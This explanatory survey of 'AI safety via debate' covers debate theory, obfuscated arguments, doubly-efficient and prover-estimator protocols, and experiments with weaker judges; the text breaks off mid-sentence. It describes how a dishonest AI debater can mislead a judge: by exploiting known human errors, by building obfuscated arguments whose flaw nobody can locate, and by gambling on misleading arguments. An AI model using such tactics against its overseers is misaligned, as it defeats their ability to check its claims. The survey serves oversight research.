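There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge could test all sixteen numbers, but under the rules of this debate Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that count again.

| Alice's claim | Her split | True counts | Bob's choice |
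|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 2 primes in 9–12 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 1 prime in 9–10 | 9 is prime and 10 is not | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Apart from some easy additions, the debate took four choices and one check instead of sixteen checks.

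With each choice, Bob claims an error in Alice's count. The judge can't verify his claim about 9–16 without counting the primes in that range herself, but she doesn't have to, because Alice's next split narrows the claim. The judge rules only on the last claim, which is about a single number.

Alice can't hide the error by splitting the total differently. If she says 5 and 2 instead of 4 and 3, her mistake is in the lower half, and Bob chooses that half. Whenever the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. If she truthfully says six, she can also give true numbers for every part of every split. Bob then loses because any path he chooses ends at a true statement.

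Doubling the range adds only one choice. For the numbers up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰), the debaters need 20 choices, and the judge still tests one number. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step.

### What the narrowing needs

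In the example about prime numbers, Alice's counts have to add up. Many conclusions don't depend on their parts so simply. Irving and colleagues say the method works perfectly when the evidence combines by an operation like addition, but may not work in general.

Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because five engineers approved it. If the approvals are independent and each one triples the odds that the bridge is safe, together they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. If all five engineers relied on the same measurement, the odds should perhaps only triple. Each approval is genuine, so Bob can't win by showing that one is false. He has to challenge the way Alice combined them, and the judge needs some understanding of probability to follow him. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that debate may fail on hard-to-judge research tasks because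 it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Random processes cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice has to report a typical series of 20 coin tosses and reports 20 heads. The chance of getting 20 heads is about one in a million, but each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues found no natural set of rules for questions about such processes and left the problem open.

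It is also useful to see what happens when debaters don't have to commit to totals at all. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a simpler game in which debaters only reveal facts, one at a time, and the judge can verify one of them. Lying about a fact is a bad move, because the opponent can point to the lie and the judge can test it. But the truth can lose even when every revealed fact is true:

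- If the question is whether all 100 parts of a machine work, and they do, the honest debater has to show all 100. The liar only has to avoid helping.
- If the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, one part that nobody has shown can leave the judge at 50–50.
- A liar can raise unlikely problems that take several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

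Commitments like those in the prime game would help with the machine. A debater who denies that all 100 parts work would have to name a faulty one, and the debaters could split a claim about whether a total is odd or even the same way they would split a count. But a liar could still waste time with distractions. Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign that designers can measure. If the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, it probably doesn't reliably reflect the truth.

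Bob also has to know which half is false. If he guesses, and exactly one half is false at each split, he has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false statement about 9, which is no better than testing one number at random. If the range has a million numbers, his chance is about one in a million.

Finding the right half can take far more work than judging the debate. The fastest known method for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. For *n* = 200, the judge would follow 200 choices and test one number, but Bob would need about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any computer can perform. The 2018 theory avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters can face obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the error. Later rules, such as those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive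 Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), restrict how Alice may split a claim.

Finally, the dispute has to end in a fact the judge can check herself. For example, she can multiply 3 by 3 or open a document to see whether it contains a certain sentence. But if two debaters disagree about whether a coin landed heads and she never sees the coin, further argument won't help her decide.

### The complexity ladder

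Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, to estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The program takes a question *q* and the debaters' statements as input, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. In the formulas below, ∃*x* means "there is an *x*" and ∀*y* means "for every *y*".

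| Statements by debaters | Formula | Class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | The judge can answer alone |
| One | ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | There is an answer that the judge can check |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | There is an answer to which no valid critique exists |
| A number that can grow with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Alice can answer every objection, every objection to her answers, and so on |

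If the judge can compare any two destinations, the holiday question needs only two statements. Alice looks for a destination so good that Bob can't name a better one. If the judge can't compare them reliably, perhaps because she has forgotten about her passport, the debaters need more statements.

PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can test the numbers one after another and remember only the running count. Finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains problems outside P. Irving and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE, a debate between perfect debaters leads some polynomial-time judge to the right answer. Li and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics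 to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

Saunders and colleagues relate these levels to what people must do in training. When a model learns by imitation, people must solve the task themselves, which corresponds to P. With ordinary human feedback, they must check the model's answer without help, which corresponds to NP. At the next level, Σ₂P, a critic challenges the answer, and people only need to recognise whether a critique is valid. One level higher, they judge critiques of critiques.

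This formalizes the idea that judging one claimed error is easier than auditing the whole output. But the formula requires that no valid critique exists, and a real critic's failure to raise one doesn't establish that.

Complexity theory also gives an estimate of the judge's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a game in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of the step, Alice's result for it and the two values that went into it. If the computation has *s* steps, each producing one bit, the judge reads at most

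log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. Alice, however, has to write out a million results, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and list tests with real language models as an open problem.

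### Why the theorem doesn't settle the practical question

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". *H* never makes a mistake, but people do, and a debater can exploit a mistake she knows about in advance. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime. Alice can claim that there are 26 primes up to 100, instead of 25, and count 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly narrows the dispute to 91, but the judge still rules for Alice. She may be able to win this way every time, even if the judge is right about the other 99 numbers.

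In this case Bob can rescue the debate by pointing out that 91 is 7 × 13. Many human mistakes can't be corrected so briefly. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Bob may need premises that the judge rejects even though both debaters accept them. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them or giving more weight to the better ones. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments with people can resolve such uncertainties about human reasoning. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) still treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

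Judges may also have to follow reasoning about things they don't understand. In the long-proof example, the dispute might shrink to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". If both debaters accept the premises, a judge with basic mathematical training may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing either term. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, with good reason, because an inference can look valid to someone who doesn't know the terms and still contain a flaw that a specialist would notice. A debate may also be so long that the judge can check each step but loses track of the whole.

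The theorem says equally little about whether training will produce good debaters. It describes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees that self-play will reach it. They describe one way in which training could go wrong:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies.
2. Because nobody lies any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

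A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. If only winning counts, a misleading argument that works one time in five is a better choice than an honest one that works one time in ten, even if it usually makes the defeat worse. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could award a score instead of just naming a winner, so that a debater whose gamble fails gets a lower score. But scoring requires more information from the judge.

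### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models weren't good enough to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier they trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge. They couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

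With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest debater's task was harder than a single choice between two digits, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the liar's best result.

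These figures come from games in which the liar had to name a digit at the start. When the liar did not have to name one and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The drop supports the idea that commitments make lying harder, as they do in the prime game.

The liar succeeded mostly with 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. A likely reason is that the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater couldn't show a black spot where an 8 would have a white line. An honest debater can thus lose when the rules exclude the evidence that would refute the lie.

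The experiment tested whether selected true evidence helps a weak judge, which is only a small part of the proposal. The debaters were not trained to debate. Their moves came from a search program that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. The judge was not human. Because the debaters made no claims beyond the digit itself, neither could break the other's claim into parts and narrow the dispute. Tests with language models came later.

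OpenAI staff played a game that was closer to the proposal, although it produced no formal results. Two people saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about it in words, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who couldn't see the photo. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post announcing the paper, describes how such a debate might go. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument continues until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals. According to OpenAI, the honest player tended to win. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because it is hard for people to invent a detailed lie quickly, though it might not be for an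 AI system.

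## Arguments whose error nobody can locate

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins by choosing the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that real debaters often can't make that choice. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The opponent of such an *obfuscated argument* knows or suspects that something is wrong but can't say where, so the judge has no claimed error to check.

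### The debates of 2020

The physics problems involved things like an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had to find them hard, or they would not have needed a debate. Barnes and Christiano first recruited judges through Positly, an online service, and got many poor verdicts, partly because people weren't paying attention. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

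By then Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules of debate several times to stop other tricks. They introduced a fixed structure because dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. In each round the debaters state claims and objections, and the next round deals with one disputed claim. But a debater could still make several true claims that together suggested something false. So each round also includes the question of which answer is better given all these claims, and the honest side can dispute that too.

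Ambiguous wording needed a different remedy. Suppose Alice says that a train on a circular track moves "steadily". Once she knows which part of her argument Bob is attacking, she can say she meant either constant speed or constant velocity, which would rule out turning. *Cross-examination* prevents this by saving a copy of Alice when she makes the statement. Bob can later ask the copy what she meant, and it can't pick the convenient meaning because it hasn't seen the rest of the debate. If its answer contradicts Alice's, Bob shows the judge the contradiction. If the answers always agree, Alice has committed to the details in advance, and Bob can attack the one that is wrong.

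Cross-examination suits AI models because they are easy to copy. For human debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggested that a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer in the debater's place. They also suggested letting the questioner return to that point and choose again if the answer is surprising.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob gives that figure, while Alice says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. On a logarithmic scale, Alice gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so she loses about 0.09 on average by exaggerating.

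None of these changes helps when the honest debater doesn't know which claim to dispute.

### How to hide an error from yourself

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Bob correctly says that it is a product of smaller primes. He runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, and he proves that the test works.

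Alice says that the number has no smaller prime factors. She picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*, other than possibly itself.

She chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. Bob knows from his test that at least one is false. If he could reliably tell which, and keep doing so as Alice split the ranges further, he could find the factors, but no known method does that for such a large number in a reasonable time. Alice can't find the factors either, but she doesn't need to know where her error is to benefit from it.

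Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob may be able to explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in his proof is therefore good evidence that it is correct, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

The general recipe is harder to recognise. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

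They also give a version in formal logic, in which an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Let F be the false conclusion Alice wants to prove, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. Alice says that A is true and that if A, then F. If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She supports the first with two statements about B and the second with two about C:

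| What is actually the case | Alice's only false statement |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Exactly one of the four statements is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Five more rounds of splitting produce 128 statements, each about 99.2% likely to be true, but the conclusion is still false.

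Barnes and Christiano say they could build arguments of this kind for every physics problem they were studying. At the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no way to find it except to check every step. They don't report how often judges accepted such arguments. A reader who asked whether other physics experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments on purpose in ordinary language, at least in physics, but not how often trained AI debaters would produce them.

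### Why "it must be wrong somewhere" isn't enough

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and depends on all of them. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Each step is 99% likely to be true, so the judge has little reason to reject any of them, yet the argument is certainly unsound. If Bob has to name the false step, he can only guess, and he will be wrong 99 times in 100.

A judge who knows that each of an argument's 100 steps is 99% likely to be true still can't work out how reliable the whole argument is. If the steps fail independently, all 100 are true about 37% of the time. If they can only fail together, the argument is sound 99% of the time, and if there is always exactly one false step, it is never sound.

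Bob could truthfully say that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 100 true steps. If the judge accepts the objection, nobody can win with a long argument, even a sound one, but if she rejects it, a debater can win with an obfuscated one.

Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose half of the 100-step arguments she sees are sound and the other half each contain one false step. If she checks ten steps at random and finds no error, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 47.4%, by the formula in the first section. To be 90% sure of catching a single false step, she would have to check 90 of the 100.

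Two features that Barnes and Christiano considered as possible signs of an obfuscated argument also occur in honest ones. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to her answer, but an honest expert's argument often does too, because she may have relied on instinct and has to replace it with steps a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and fail if any one step fails, but honest arguments can be like that as well. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters' probabilities for the simplest claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

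One reader suggested that the debaters could also argue about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the honest side's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones got messy in many earlier problems. That is real evidence, but the judge can't check it step by step.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument fails. A short argument can meet that condition, and so can a robust one, whose conclusion fails only if many steps do. Suppose a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 of its steps are false. If it does fail, checking ten steps at random has about a 90% chance of finding a false one.

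Richard Ngo argued in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, in January 2021, that debate remained promising despite the problem. Barnes and Christiano's findings are compatible with that view. They still thought debate might verify arguments too large for people to understand unaided, provided the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. But they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. For those decisions, they were looking at ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having it defend each conclusion in a debate.

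### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything down

The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, which hides the problem, because an unlimited Bob could factor RSA-2048. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, meaning polynomial time, and wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do little work compared with what the 2018 theory allowed.

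The simplest protocol uses cross-examination:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, including each point where she relies on human judgement.
2. Bob reads all of it and names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgement.

If the work takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* × log *T*. The number of questions people must answer doesn't depend on *T*. For a 500-page contract, human raters might read only a few sentences.

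This rules out obfuscation because a person must be able to judge every step. No person can tell by reading "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*" whether it is true, so Alice would have to write out a separate division for every candidate factor, and there are far too many. In the 100-step example, Bob makes 100 predictions of what a person would say, one per step, and names the step that a person would reject.

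The drawback is that a complete, human-readable argument has to exist and be short enough to write. The readers who commented on *Debate update* had proposed something similar, and the reply there was that it works but gives up the original hope of judging arguments too long for anyone to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a software example, in which a model that submits a large code change would have to document in full how and why every piece works, so that the documentation already addresses any plausible criticism.

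People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for human judgements that vary at random. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

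Small errors in the estimates can add up over a long argument, so this theorem also assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to them. If every estimate shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *Kε*, for some number *K*. The honest side then wins at least 60% of debates, and the majority verdict of 101 repeated debates would be right about 98% of the time. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, *K* is about 100 and *K*² is 10,000, far more than the 100 steps the judge was trying to avoid checking.

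Even when *K* is 1, the "constant" number of human judgements can be very large. The published protocol requires Alice's estimate to be within about a sixth of a percentage point of the true share, and with its constants the judge needs millions of human answers to settle one disputed step. A version of the proof that the authors checked in Lean uses different constants. The theorem describes how the amount of work grows with the length of the argument, but doesn't estimate the work a real debate would take.

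The theory makes two more assumptions that matter in practice. It assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues point out that it therefore can't describe a person who checks a step and gets it wrong. Their own guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when human judgements are wrong on some questions.

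Their paper reports no experiments with models, but it describes how a trained system would be used. The debate would still run, but no person would judge it. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected, so their trust would depend entirely on his silence.

### Prover-estimator debate: probabilities in place of a location

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) returns to splitting a claim step by step, so that Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument. Bob now estimates how likely each step is to be true, rather than naming the false one, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

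A debate goes roughly like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice splits the argument into parts. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the whole was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities for the parts imply a different figure for the whole and she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.
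4. Alice picks one part, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
5. When they reach a part that a person can judge, the person decides whether it is true.

If Alice says that Bob's last probability is too low, her reward in the final round is

(1 if the part is true, 0 if it is false) − (Bob's probability).

If she says it is too high, the sign is reversed. Bob always loses what she gains.

Consider the argument with 100 steps and one false step again. Bob says that the conclusion has no support, because exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step 99%, and his figures are consistent. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time. The other time, she loses 0.99. Her average reward is

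0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Under the older rules, Alice won if Bob couldn't locate the error in her argument. Now she gains nothing from the argument if she can't locate the error either.

Bob can't just doubt every step. If he gives each step of a sound argument only a 50% chance of being true, Alice can pick any step, have a person confirm it, and gain 0.5. But suppose he dishonestly claims that a sound 100-step argument has exactly one false step, and gives each step a 99% chance of being true, as he did with the flawed argument. Alice knows that all the steps are true, but she gains only 0.01 whichever one she picks, so Bob can reject a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

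The *stability* assumption excludes such arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. The 100-step argument has a *ρ* of 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, someone has to discredit 50 of the 200. If they choose the 50 at random, each study has a 25% chance of being discredited, but the majority is certain to disappear. That gives a *ρ* of 4.

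The paper proves that if Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least a certain positive reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. It also proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy, requiring somewhat more computation than hers, that keeps her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn. This second result holds even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated, so if the rules fail, they fail by rejecting true arguments, not by accepting false ones.

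Stability also determines how many debates training needs. If Alice splits each claim into ten parts for five rounds and Bob chooses parts at random, as he has to when he can't find the error, it takes around 10⁵ = 100,000 debates to reach a single flaw. With a *ρ* of 4, the new rules need on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024. But the rules don't help with the fragile argument. If Alice splits each claim in it into two parts for seven rounds, each split has a *ρ* of 2, and training needs on the order of 2⁷ = 128 debates, which is about as fast as checking the argument's steps at random.

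The guarantee has other limits:

- *The number of parts.* Bob has to state a probability for every combination of true and false parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and the bound on his computation grows even faster, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time. (The single round with 100 parts above is a simplification.)
- *Finding Bob.* The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him needs the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. Training has to find him in some other way.
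- *Averages.* The rules reward correct answers on average. They don't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error in its main theorem, which is about hidden errors. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one part given the others. Three researchers, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision, which uses the probability of each part by itself. Others could benefit from their discovery without reading every proof in the field, but the case shows that an error can remain for a year even in a short argument.

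The paper suggests using different methods for different kinds of claim. Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, meaning one false step can ruin them, so debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean. Prover-estimator debate could handle claims that rest on many uncertain observations. It is less clear how to handle a long argument that is both fragile and impossible to formalise, such as a plan that works only if 40 informal predictions all come true.

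The paper contains no experiments with models, but it gives advice for running them. For example, Bob could estimate his probabilities from repeated samples of a model's answers. Developers should also update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

### The 2026 follow-up and the cost to the judge

*Debate is efficient with your time*, the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues from the previous section, extends cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice also writes out the computation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a wrong step in it. The judge can therefore leave most of that work to the debaters.

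The paper also proves that its logarithmic bound can't be improved much. If the answer depends on every one of the question's *n* bits, the judge must read at least about log₂(*n*) bits, or 20 for a question of a million bits. If she may choose at random what to read and be wrong up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

Obfuscated arguments can't arise here because these debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' computing power is limited. They also leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect, and how to count questions about human values. The paper reports no tests with models.

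For a computation with 100 simple steps, the judge would read only ten bits. But if Bob can't find the error, he still has to name a step, and 99 times out of 100 that step will be correct.

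## Debate experiments with human and weaker model judges

Debate theory assumes the judge can correctly settle the last small dispute. Only experiments can show whether judges weaker than the debaters can do this.

The early experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for two competing answers, but the arguments did not help them choose. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge but let the debaters quote from it. Judges did better with a debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues repeated this in 2024 with language models as debaters, and software marked each quotation that matched the story. The judge could trust the quoted words without reading the story, though not the debater's interpretation of them. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly,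 compared with 60% without help, and model judges 76% compared with 48%. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and most of debate's advantage over answering alone disappeared. The earlier gains may have come from showing the judge hidden evidence rather than from helping the judge evaluate an argument.

In three studies from 2026, the debaters had greater ability or knowledge than the judges, but no hidden text. This setup is closer to the situation oversight has to deal with.

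### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic built on the same model said whether it agreed, so the critic never had to attack a solution it thought was right. Both argued for two rounds, and then a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

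The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only about 41% because it never recognises an incorrect solution.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
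| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave the judges something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

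The researchers identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at recognising wrong solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must test the critic's claim instead of trusting it. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this recognition. The judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

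Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of problems but classifying 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Some of that difference comes from guessing, as with the judging of mathematical answers. But the difference was just as present in the pairings where debate failed, so it isn't enough to make a critic useful. The critic must also notice errors that the judge would miss.

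Argument after the opening statements added almost nothing. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If an opening statement gives an input that makes a program fail, there may be nothing left for further debate to narrow down. The result applies only to judging finished answers, and longer debates might still be useful for training.

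### Two advisers who disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a cooperative alternative called *disagreement resolution*. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could change their answers. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions.

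| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Two advisers who don't respond to each other | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| Always choosing the more accurate adviser | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Judges averaged 49.2% with debate, far above the unaided judge. But one of the two debated answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. Judges did better when the same models gave their arguments separately, which suggests that the exchange made the choice harder.

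Jiang and colleagues emphasise that disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. When both models settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never caught it. With the first pair of models, always choosing Claude Sonnet 4's original answer would have done better than any of the three methods, but the judge would have needed to know in advance which model was more accurate.

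Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. The method may therefore help two honest models correct each other, but it offers little protection against two models that share an error or act deceptively. It beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones, who could apparently make some use of the conflict between the debaters.

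### People with mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied judges who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also misjudge a statement about 1970s policy towards them. About half of the human participants began with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one.

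Each participant in the debate group chose one of two statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where one model argued for a randomly assigned statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so answering at random the second time would also have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to clearly distinguish a final score of 57.6% from either 50% or 48.8%. Adding the participants who read the same debates before a group discussion gives better evidence. The combined group's accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, rising to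 74% among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Model judges without any implanted belief started much higher, probably because they had met the facts in training:

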